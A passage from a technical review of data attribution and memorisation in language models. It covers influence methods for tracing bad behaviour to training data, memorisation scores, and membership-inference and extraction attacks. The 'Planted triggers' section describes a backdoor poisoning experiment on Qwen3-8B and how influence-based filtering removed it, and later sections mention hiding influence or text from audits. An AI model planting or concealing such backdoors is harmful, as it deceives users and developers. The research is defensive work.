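Replacing the loss with the target logit greatly improved TracIn but made the inverse-Hessian estimate worse. This reversed their ranking, since TracIn had been clearly inferior when both methods used the loss. Representation similarity scored 0.216, close to guessing, because it ignores the labels.

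When TracIn used the target logit, 83% of its 4,500 top-ranked images had wrong labels, compared with 54% when it used the loss. Removing those images and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for the logit ranking and 1.1 for the loss ranking. Small differences in these retraining results may be chance, since removing a random 1% of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, while removing a random 5% lowered it by only 0.8. When only 5% of labels were wrong, TracIn with the logit was still the best combination, but its average precision fell to 0.329.

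### Wrong answers and mismatched explanations

The choice of behaviour matters more for a language model, because a response can be partly right and partly wrong. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset. Each response gives an explanation and then the letter of its answer. In 500 examples they changed the letter to a wrong one. In one of these, the explanation correctly gives the length of a car key as about 2 inches, but the letter is the one for "2 feet". In another 500 they kept the correct letter but swapped in an explanation from an unrelated question.

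They ranked the training examples by their effect on 500 clean questions. When they measured the logit or the margin of the answer letter, average precision for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94, depending on the method. When they measured the loss on the explanation, it was only 0.11 to 0.13, barely better than random order at about 0.10. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where gradient similarity scored 0.596 with the explanation loss and 0.242 with the answer margin.

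The loss on the whole response averages over every token, so a single wrong letter after a long explanation barely changes it. This loss detected bad explanations better than bad answers. The same pattern appeared in two other open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it is not specific to Qwen.

These results also help explain why representation similarity did so well in the 2024 study, where the harmful and harmless examples were about obviously different things. In the ScienceQA data, a question with a wrong answer looks almost exactly like one with a right answer, and representation similarity alone had an average precision of 0.100, no better than chance. When Li and colleagues multiplied it by the two terms it lacks, the training signal and the behaviour signal, average precision rose to 0.984 for wrong answers and 0.509 for mismatched explanations. Neither term helped on its own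 in the middle layers of the network, where the combination worked best.

### Planted triggers

The backdoor experiment used the same model and questions. Of the 5,000 training examples, 500 were poisoned and taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in one kind of context. Another 500 contained a trigger in a different context but had the correct answer. A good detector should flag only the poisoned examples, so it cannot succeed just by searching for the trigger.

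After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of the triggered test questions and stayed about 94% accurate on the others. Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by their influence on the planted behaviour, removed the top 500 and fine-tuned the model again. There were 500 poisoned examples, so precision and recall are equal at this cut-off.

| Ranking | Average precision | Poison among the top 500 | Attack success after removal |
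|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, answer logit | 0.872 | 84% | 5.3% |
| TracIn, answer margin | 0.782 | 75% | 5.1% |
| TracIn, loss on whole response | 0.481 | 50% | 56% |
| TracIn, loss on explanation | 0.104 | 11% | 80% |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 49% | 57% |
| Random order | 0.105 | 11% | 81% |
| Removing exactly the poison | – | 100% | 5.0% |

Ordinary mistakes would account for about the remaining 5%, so TracIn with the answer logit effectively removed the backdoor, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean questions. The attack also failed with the answer margin, even though that score left about a quarter of the poisoned examples in the data.

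The two rankings that found about half of the poison were much less reliable. After filtering with representation similarity, attack success averaged 57% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. Representation similarity also flagged 21% of the harmless examples with a trigger, twice the rate of random selection, while TracIn with the answer logit flagged 0.1% of them.

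Of the four gradient methods, only TracIn worked here. Gradient similarity and two methods designed for larger models, TRAK and LESS, reached an average precision of at most 0.221 even with their best choice of behaviour. Filtering with that choice left the attack almost intact. TracIn's use of checkpoints plausibly explains its advantage, since an example's gradient shrinks once the model has learned the example.

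The results for Gemma were similar. TracIn rose from 0.246 with the response loss to 0.855 with the answer logit. Llama learned the backdoor less well, giving the planted answer only 49% of the time, and TracIn reached just 0.464, compared with 0.626 for representation similarity. Measuring the right behaviour therefore makes a method more likely to work, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on another model.

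### Tracing a bad answer through activations

The RepT method, from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), represents each example by two lists of numbers joined together. The first contains the network's activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that response. A training example's score is the cosine similarity between its joined list and that of a bad answer.

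On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RepT found 250 harmful examples among 5,000 with an average precision of at least 0.997. It found the same number of examples with a planted trigger with an average precision of 1.000. LESS, the best of the gradient methods on the harmful examples, scored between 0.59 and 0.73 on them and at most 0.11 on the trigger. RepT also found factual errors, such as texts that had replaced silver with sodium, with an average precision of 0.93 or more. It can then score individual tokens, and in one case it highlighted the wrong chemical symbol as the source of the error.

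Li and colleagues attribute part of the gradient methods' poor performance to text length. Short responses tend to have larger gradients because a long response averages over many tokens, so a dot product of gradients can rank short, irrelevant examples first. Cosine similarity removes this effect because it compares only the gradients' directions. RepT is also faster than the standard influence function, taking about 22 minutes on Llama 2 7B instead of 20 hours.

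RepT's near-perfect scores come from tests in which the harmful response usually differs from a harmless one early. Responses in the ScienceQA data end with the answer, so a gradient at the first token may contain little information about a wrong letter many tokens later. A defender using RepT on such data would probably need to take the gradient at the answer instead.

### Unsafe examples among safe refusals

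Real fine-tuning data often contains harmful requests followed by polite refusals, which developers include to make a model safer. Deleting these refusals along with the harmful answers would defeat the purpose of filtering. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that trace model behaviour to training data, measures how much such refusals interfere with detecting harmful answers.

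The training data contained fewer than 100 unsafe examples hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations, and each influence method received 10 to 30 other unsafe examples as queries. A second version of the test added 66 to 121 safe refusals. The table gives average precision over three sources of unsafe data, using Llama 3.1 8B for the methods that need a trained model. Wildguard and Llama Guard are moderation classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text.

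| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Representation similarity fell from first place to well below both classifiers. A refusal and a harmful answer to the same kind of request have similar activations, and many of the examples the influence methods ranked highest were refusals. The classifiers' performance barely changed, because they had been trained to assess the response as well as its topic. No method performed best on every task in the benchmark, and for common kinds of harmful text a ready-made classifier is the safer choice.

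The comparison is closer in Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They ran a classifier over about 42,000 conversations and manually checked the conversations it flagged (fewer than 200 in each case). They then used the confirmed unsafe examples as queries for a method based on gradient similarity. The model's own harmful outputs had made poor queries, because most of the words in a long harmful answer are harmless and dilute the signal.

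With refusals in the mixture, the method's average precision on Llama 3 8B was 0.52 for unsafe examples from real chatbot users, compared with 0.445 for Wildguard. On a second dataset of more explicit harm, Wildguard scored higher, at 0.859 to the method's 0.741. After Pan and colleagues removed the top 100 examples and retrained, the share of harmful test prompts that the model complied with fell from 50% to 5% on the second dataset, whereas filtering with Llama Guard left it at 50%.

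The two filters had removed the same number of unsafe examples from that dataset. One explanation is that influence picks out the most damaging examples, as Pan and colleagues argue. But the test had only 20 prompts, and retraining adds more randomness. On the chatbot data, success fell only from 93% to 87%, a difference of two prompts out of 30.

Influence has a clearer advantage when no classifier exists for the problem. Pan and colleagues added 150 gender-biased examples to 10,000 short biographies labelled with occupations, and used 50 biased predictions from the model as queries. Influence scores found the added examples with an average precision of 0.47 for Llama and 0.53 for Gemma, compared with 0.09 for a general-purpose text-similarity tool. Filtering reduced the bias more in Gemma than in Llama. Llama recognised male physicians as physicians (rather than nurses) 16 percentage points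 more often than female physicians before filtering, and 14 points more often afterwards. For Gemma, the gap fell from 8 points to 2.

### What a defender must know first

All the successful searches started from a suspected behaviour. The defender had a bad answer, examples of unsafe text, or clean questions and a good idea of which part of the response might be wrong. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the queries in the ScienceQA backdoor experiment. The table gives the average precision of TracIn with the answer logit. A random ordering scores 0.105.

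| Questions used as queries | Measuring the planted wrong answer | Measuring the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 0.872 | 0.061 |
| Without the trigger | 0.308 | 0.165 |

A defender who tested only ordinary questions would find little, even after guessing which wrong answer to measure. The score of 0.061 is a special case because it is close to the lowest possible average precision, which is about 0.052 for 500 poisoned examples in 5,000. The poisoned examples must therefore have been near the bottom of the ranking, as expected, since they make the correct answer less likely on triggered questions. Someone who knew the trigger but not the planted answer could have looked for them there.

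Scores that need no query do not solve the problem. Ranking the examples by gradient length, which is closely related to self-influence, gave an average precision of 0.115. As with other repeated errors, training on one poisoned example helps the model fit the others, so none of them gets an unusually high score.

The first query has to come from somewhere else, such as a user's report, a manual check of some of the data or a moderation classifier. Influence scores can then be used to list the training examples that probably caused that known case. They cannot show that a dataset is free of backdoors, because a trigger that nobody suspects will not appear in any query. Pan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might alter training examples to hide their influence.

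### Whether influential pretraining text is relevant

Even with the right query, a highly ranked example may not contain what the defender expects. The researchers could check this in the fine-tuning experiments because they had planted the bad examples themselves. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) applied a similar control to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general text.

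They trained one small language model on the full training text and another on the same text without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible. They then ranked the training sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version, and counted how many of the top ten were among the removed sentences. The subtraction focuses the ranking on the difference between the correct and incorrect versions, and resembles the answer margin in the ScienceQA tests.

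The models were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten training examples contained the pattern. The best result was 51% for two other grammatical patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives, because the correct and incorrect test sentences differ by a single word. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% with one training collection and 26% with Wikipedia.

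Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but a sentence like it can help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

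The facts were also hard to remove. Deleting the sentences that appeared to support them lowered the models' accuracy on facts by less than 4 percentage points, and a check confirmed that the removed sentences were responsible for only 52 facts in one model and 261 in the other. A model can apparently learn many of its facts from scattered hints. A false fact planted during fine-tuning has far fewer sources, which may be why it is easier to trace. When Jiao and colleagues replaced names in fine-tuning texts to create false facts, the top 50 results from gradient similarity contained 63% of the supporting examples for Llama 3.1 8B, twice as many as a keyword search found.

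The pretraining experiment used small models, trained each only once, and ranked a sample of 5 million sentences. Despite these limits, it gives a reason for caution about using influence scores to decide which authors deserve payment or whose text to delete. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken attributions could lead to unfair compensation or unwarranted blame. Someone who claims that a model learned a fact from a particular article would need to read the article and, where possible, compare the model with one trained without it.

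## Separating memorised text from common text in language models

A language model can continue a passage correctly without having stored it. It needs only the pattern to count from 1 to 1,000, and it may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that placeholder name is common. Testing whether a model has stored a particular letter or poem therefore requires a score that discounts such guesses.

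Retraining models after deleting text shows how hard it is to tell memorised text from common text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected the 50-token training sequences whose second half a model produced exactly when given the first half. A model with 1.6 billion parameters completed about 152,000 sequences this way. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

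The researchers looked up some of the surviving sequences in the training data and found near-duplicates of each one. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a collected sequence, only about 1% survived, and more of the survivors were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A correct completion can therefore come from the passage itself, a near-duplicate or a pattern, and memorisation scores differ in which of these they count.

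### The counterfactual score

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapts Feldman and Zhang's score for image labels to text. A passage's score is the average accuracy on it of models trained with the passage minus that of models trained without it. Accuracy is the share of the passage's tokens that a model predicts correctly with its top guess, given the true text up to that point. Common text scores low because models trained without a particular copy predict it almost as well.

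The experiment used about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections: news articles (RealNews), general web pages (C4) and English Wikipedia. For each collection, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on random quarters of the documents, so each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. Rankings from separate groups of models agreed closely once each group had 100 to 200 models. *TRAP* uses a version that needs far less computation, with two models trained on opposite halves of the data. Its estimate is correct on average, but any single result depends heavily on chance in the split and the training.

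These documents from the news collection show the range of scores.

| Document | Score |
|---|---|
| Press notice written entirely in capitals | 0.65 |
| Page mixing English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| Soup recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| Report on a Texas student's suspension from school | 0.28 |
| Automated article on new stock options for one company | 0.04 |

Text with unusual formatting or a mixture of languages got most of the highest scores, followed by reports of specific events. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the content is sensitive. The automated article scored low because the collection contained many others that differed only in the company and the figures. Some garbled pages also scored low, because even the models trained on them failed to learn them.

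The scores would probably be lower in a large modern model. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes through the data, whereas developers of large models usually make far fewer. Scores rose steadily with the number of passes, and overfitting began after about five. After all 60, the models correctly predicted 48% of tokens in the news articles they had trained on and 31% in new ones, so even an average article scored roughly 0.17.

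About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). The trend is the opposite in tests that check whether a model outputs training text, where models reproduce frequently repeated text more often.

### How a near-duplicate hides memorisation

Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical versions of a letter. Models trained on neither version get 30% of the letter's tokens right, and models trained on either or both get 90%. Training on the letter therefore raises accuracy by 0.60. But if a researcher leaves out only one version, the score is zero, because the other version keeps accuracy at 90%.

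Training on random samples recovers part of the score, as it does with duplicate images. If each model trains on a random quarter of the data, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the models trained without the first version have the second. The average accuracy without the first version is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45, so the score is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. The table extends the example to more versions.

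| Versions of the letter | Score, leaving out one version | Score, random halves | Score, random quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A model trained on the full dataset would get 90% of the letter right in every row, so the falling scores do not mean it has stored less.

The example assumes that a model learns as much from one version of a text as from ten, which exaggerates the effect for real text. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) describes a test in which eight exact copies of a passage were always in the training data of a small language model, and the researchers tried to detect whether a ninth was there too. Their advantage over guessing was 0.74, compared with 0.03 in a similar test with images. Each extra copy of a text lowers the loss a little further.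 Repetition therefore weakens the evidence that a particular copy was in the data, but does not always erase it.

### The influence of every text on every other

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of training records on one another, which self-influence misses. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, on question-answer pairs. 1,000 of these pairs appeared once, and another 100 questions appeared five times each, once with the real answer and four times with one random token of the answer changed. They trained 1,000 models on random halves of these 1,500 records. For every pair of records, they then computed how much including one in training lowered the loss on the other, which gave about 2.25 million influences.

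| Average for each record | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Overlap between the generated and true answers (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking by self-influence would put the unique records first, but the model reproduced the repeated answers about five times better. It did not always reproduce them exactly. For a question about the name "Chilean sea bass", it gave most of the stored answer word for word but changed the date and the identity of the fish wholesaler who invented the name.

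Self-influence fell to about a third of its value for unique records. Under the assumptions of the letter example, having five versions of a record and training on random halves of the data would have cut self-influence to a sixteenth. A version with one changed token therefore only partly replaces the original.

The last row of the table is more useful for finding duplicates. A unique record influences the model's performance on itself far more than any other record does, but a record's near-duplicates influence that performance about as much as the record itself. Meeus and colleagues tried the same ratio on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, looking only at those with above-average self-influence. The image with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The five images with the next-lowest ratios also had near-duplicates.

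The full set of influences shows that copies exist but understates how much the model has stored. With five versions of the letter and models trained on random halves of the data, each version has an influence of about 0.04. These sum to only 0.19, but the five versions' combined influence is 0.60, which can be measured only by leaving out all five at once. Cooper and colleagues accordingly count near-duplicates of training text as part of the training data, so a passage counts as unseen only if the training data contained nothing close to it.

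Someone has to decide which texts are similar enough to count as copies, and software that looks for shared phrases can miss some. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on many versions of a recent text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters then completed the original word for word, without having trained on an intact copy. A dishonest developer could use the same method to hide text from a search of the training data.

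### Estimating how common a passage is

All these experiments require training many models, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that needs only the finished model and a sample of its training data. They split a training passage into a beginning p and a continuation s, and count it as memorised if

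P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to give the continuation a reasonably high probability after its true beginning. The second compares that probability with P(s), the average probability of the same continuation after 5,000 random pieces of training text. If a name has a probability of 0.02 after its true beginning and 0.01 on average, the ratio is 2 and the name is just common. If the average is instead 0.00001, the ratio is 2,000, so the model strongly associates the name with that beginning.

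To check the ratio against the counterfactual score, the researchers retrained a small model without each of 50 Wikipedia passages in turn. The correlation was 0.71, high enough to rank passages roughly. They then applied both conditions to two families of open models, Llama and OPT. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for continuations that were names of people, places or organisations. Even among passages that occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

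A model may have memorised a passage that fails the second condition. Tiwari and colleagues note that training on a passage can raise P(s) as well as P(s | p), which lowers the ratio. Predictable text can also meet the condition. The continuation "26, 27, 28" is easy to guess, but it gets a high ratio because it is far more likely after "23, 24, 25" than after a random sentence. The researchers set the threshold n at the average ratio for continuations they considered easy to predict, so some predictable text can still exceed it. The percentages depend on this choice of n.

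### Comparing with the best a model could do without the text

Contextual memorisation keeps the retraining but sets a higher bar. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained without a string first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and later gets worse, as it overfits to other strings. They compare the model trained with the string against the lowest loss that the other model reaches at any point in training:

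contextual score = (lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) / lowest loss without the string

If the result is negative, the score is zero. Their version of the counterfactual score has the same form, but uses the other model's loss at the same stage of training instead of its lowest loss. Suppose the model trained with the string has a loss of 0.6, and the other model's loss is now 1.5 but was 0.9 at its lowest. The counterfactual score is (1.5 − 0.6)/1.5 = 0.60, and the contextual score is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.9 = 0.33. The contextual score can never be higher than the counterfactual score, because the other model's lowest loss can't be higher than its current loss.

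Zhang and colleagues kept training their models long after the models had begun to overfit, so part of the gap their scores measure may come from the models getting worse at documents they had not seen.

The choice of measure can reverse the order in which strings count as memorised. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on an artificial language and tracked three strings that appeared with different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed level, the most frequent string was memorised after 6 passes through the data and the others after 10 and 12. Under the counterfactual and contextual measures, the rarest string was memorised first. The model could learn much of the frequent string from similar strings, so it took longer to outperform a model that had never trained on that string.

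Retraining for every string still takes a lot of compute, so for real text Ghosh and colleagues compared two existing models. They tested OLMo 1B, which had trained on a different collection of text, on 10,000 sequences that earlier work had listed as memorised by Pythia 1B. OLMo did at least as well as Pythia on 38.5% of them. They conclude that these sequences are predictable from context and that the earlier test therefore exaggerates memorisation.

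That is convincing for lists of dates and repeated phrases, but not for everything on the list. Both models also completed a Bible passage and a checksum, a random-looking string of characters that many websites copy along with a popular piece of software. Nobody could guess the checksum from context, so it probably appeared in both training collections and both models stored it. A famous song lyric could pass as "common text" in the same way. Agreement between two models therefore doesn't show that a passage is predictable unless the second model's training data did not contain it.

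### Repeated and rare passages during training

Models may also memorise text that appears many times in a different way from text that appears once or twice. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied this in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), using Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, which have public checkpoints from throughout training. They call a memorised sequence "recited" if it occurs more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if it occurs up to five times. For each model they chose 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences and 64 that the model could not complete, half of them frequent and half rare. They excluded code and sequences with repeating patterns.

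At each checkpoint, they simulated a training step and split its effect on a sequence's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss) × (size of the update) × cos(angle)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss responds to changes in the parameters. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that would lower the loss fastest. A positive alignment means the step improves the model's prediction of the sequence. TracIn's product of gradients combines similar factors into one number.

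In Pythia 1B, memorised sequences aligned more closely with updates from their own text than other sequences did. The alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the rest. Training on other data tended to undo what the model had learned about recited sequences but had little effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues infer that recited text needs frequent repetition to restore what other training erases, while recollected text can survive without it. If they are right, removing duplicates from a training set would not prevent all memorisation.

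They also tested whether memorisation is predictable before training ends. By step 10,000, less than a tenth of the way through, a simple classifier predicted which sequences Pythia 1B would eventually memorise with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% using the loss alone. Accuracy peaked at 96.1% by step 40,000. The measurements added to the loss helped more in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, raising accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

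The sample had only 128 sequences, so the difference between 84.4% and 90.6% is eight sequences. Half of the sample was memorised, a far higher share than in a whole training set. If one sequence in 100 were memorised and the classifier were right 90% of the time on both kinds, only about 8% of the sequences it flagged would be memorised. Eichin and colleagues present the classifier as a check on their explanation, and making its measurements for an entire training set would take too much compute. The labels were not fully stable either. Between 10% and 20% of the sequences on the published list of memorised text failed the same exact-match test when the researchers repeated it, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

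### Code that works the same but reads differently

Two programs can do the same thing with different variable names, comments and structure. If a model learns a company's pricing rules from its source code and reproduces them in differently written code, a test for matching text will find nothing. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, therefore ran the code as well as comparing its text.

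The researchers took functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program, from the later training data of four open models. They used a language model to select those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules. They gave each of the four models a function's opening line and some of the code before it, and had it write the rest of the function. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten different inputs and compared everything they did, including their error messages and changes to files.

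A function counts as functionally memorised if the model's version behaves identically to the original on at least 80% of the inputs but has a BLEU overlap with it below 0.75, and a reference model's version does not behave the same way. The reference model was usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model. This test applies the counterfactual idea to behaviour instead of wording.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a function with a different structure and a text overlap of only 0.26, but it gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's version matched on none. For OLMo 3 32B, a text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged, and 66.9% of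 the functions that the text comparison flagged did not behave like the original.

Near-duplicates in meaning also matter. Python functions whose behaviour, but not text, OLMo 3 32B reproduced had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The functions reproduced only in behaviour had fewer than one textual near-duplicate on average, so removing copied text from the training data would leave most of their counterparts in place.

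The execution test takes two to five minutes per function. As a faster alternative, Meeus and colleagues asked language models to judge whether two functions do the same thing. The best model found 68% of the true matches and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. Only about 2% of the functions it judged were true matches, so roughly four in ten of the model's flags would be wrong. The model would therefore work best as a filter before the execution test.

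The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with an earlier checkpoint. The later model has also trained on a great deal of other code, so it may simply be better at programming. It could write a standard sorting routine correctly without having memorised anyone's version. Fixed values that are not public knowledge are much stronger evidence of memorisation, because programming skill would not supply them.

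## Whether the examples flagged as memorised can be extracted

Much earlier research assumes that if membership inference easily detects a record, that record is also at risk of extraction. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained over 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to about 50 million passages of web text.

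### The likelihood-ratio attack

Their test was the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known methods of membership inference. The attacker trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so any given passage is in the training data of about half of them. The attacker then measures each reference model's loss on the passage and fits two bell curves, one to the losses of the models that trained on it and one to those of the rest.

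The last step is to measure the target model's loss on the passage, s, and see which curve it fits better. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, write the comparison as

LiRA score = N(s | μ_in, σ_in²) / N(s | μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of a bell curve at s, μ is its mean and σ its standard deviation. A score above 1 favours the view that the passage was in the training data. To turn scores into decisions, the attacker picks a threshold that only a small share of passages from outside the training data exceed.

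Suppose models trained on a passage have an average loss of 2.9 per token on it, models not trained on it average 3.0, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.92, it is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 1.6 from the second, so the LiRA score is e^((1.6² − 0.4²)/2), or about 3.3.

A counterfactual memorisation score based on the same losses would be the gap between the two averages, 0.1. LiRA measures nearly the same thing, but it also accounts for how much the losses vary. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the memorisation score would still be 0.1, but the LiRA score would fall to 1.01, which is almost no evidence for or against the example having been in the training set. LiRA is also used to test one particular model, whereas a memorisation score averages over many training runs.

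### How well it works on language models

Developers of large language models usually train on most of their data only once. Hayes and colleagues did the same, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
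| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

No model reached an AUC of 0.7. If every passage had the same gap between its two bell curves, an AUC of 0.678 would correspond to a gap of only about 0.65 standard deviations. More reference models would hardly help, since doubling the number that trained on each passage from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by 0.2%. The larger models in the table also trained on more text, but when Hayes and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 8.3 million passages, LiRA still found more of the training passages for larger models.

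LiRA had an AUC of 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its full dataset. Training the same model twice on half the data, which takes the same amount of computation, raised the AUC to 0.744. But the second pass did not significantly increase the number of passages LiRA could identify at very low false-alarm rates, which matter most to somebody who wants to be sure about a particular record.

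Longer passages and those with unusual words were easier to recognise. In the 140-million-parameter model, passages from late in training also tended to be easier to recognise than earlier ones, which the model had had more time to forget. A record's exposure therefore depends partly on its place in the training order. Memorisation scores usually average over many random orders, so they do not show this effect.

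Individual decisions were unreliable even when the AUC was better than chance. The random seed, which sets the order of the data, could change whether LiRA flagged a passage. Hayes and colleagues found that many decisions were statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, even at modest false-alarm rates.

A better attack might identify more training passages. Hayes and colleagues reduced each passage to a single loss, but Rossi and colleagues note that the losses on individual tokens rise and fall together from one model to the next. Suppose two tokens' losses both shift by about 0.5 between training runs, and training on the passage lowers only the second one, by 0.2. The shared shift hides that drop in the total loss, but subtracting one token's loss from the other's cancels the shift and reveals the drop. In one test, an attack that used these correlations found up to 87.5 times more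 of the training passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% than ordinary LiRA, which found almost none. Rossi and colleagues used fine-tuned models and small networks, so the gain may be smaller for models pretrained on each passage only once.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's success by attacking models that were overconfident on their training examples.

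### Trying to extract the flagged passages

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 passages with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were in its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. The highest probability for any training passage was about 0.0067, so it would take about 340 tries to have a 90% chance of generating the rest of that passage at least once.

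The earlier version of the paper put this at about 230,000 tries. Both versions report the same measurement, a negative log-probability of about 5. With natural logarithms, which the latest version uses for its other probabilities, that is a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. The 230,000 figure appears to come from reading the 5 as a base-10 logarithm, which gives 10⁻⁵.

The correction makes it realistic to extract the easiest passage, since 340 tries take little time or money. It changes little for the others, because most of the 1,000 passages had probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁴ or less, whether or not they were in the training data. No feasible number of tries would produce passages that unlikely.

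The paper's conclusion has also become slightly more cautious. The earlier version stated that membership inference and extraction "are capturing different signals related to memorization", while the latest says that they "may capture" different signals. The caution is justified, because the experiment used one small model that had seen each passage once. Almost nothing could be extracted from it word for word, which left little variation in extraction for a membership score to predict. The comparison also began with passages that had high LiRA scores, so it does not show what scores extractable passages tend to have.

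### Passages the model has nearly learned

One wrong token is enough to fail the usual one-try extraction test. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, instead count how many tokens someone would have to correct. In their example, the training text is "Alice's ID is 123 456 789". The model gets the first digit wrong. Given the 1, it continues correctly up to the 6, then gets the 7 wrong. Given the 7, it finishes the number. The usual test would class the number as safe, although the model needs two corrections in nine digits to reproduce it.

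In Chen and Shokri's experiments, around 90% of the training sequences needed at least one correction. They call these sequences partly memorised, but their definition doesn't limit the number of corrections or require a comparison with unseen text. A model can predict many tokens in an ordinary sentence from grammar alone, so the 90% probably includes a lot of text that the model has not stored. Larger models needed fewer corrections on the same data, which is more informative than the 90% figure.

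Chen and Shokri also used a membership signal to guide generation. At each step, they compared the target model's probabilities with a reference model's to favour tokens that the target had probably learned from its training data. This recovered some ten-token continuations that the usual test had missed, although they needed one or two corrections. Continuations this short can still contain an account number.

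In this experiment, the membership signal helped with extraction because the right token was often among the model's top five or ten choices. It would help much less with most of the passages LiRA flagged in the study by Hayes and colleagues, where a probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ over 50 tokens suggests the model would need many corrections.

### Telling a real extraction from a wrong guess

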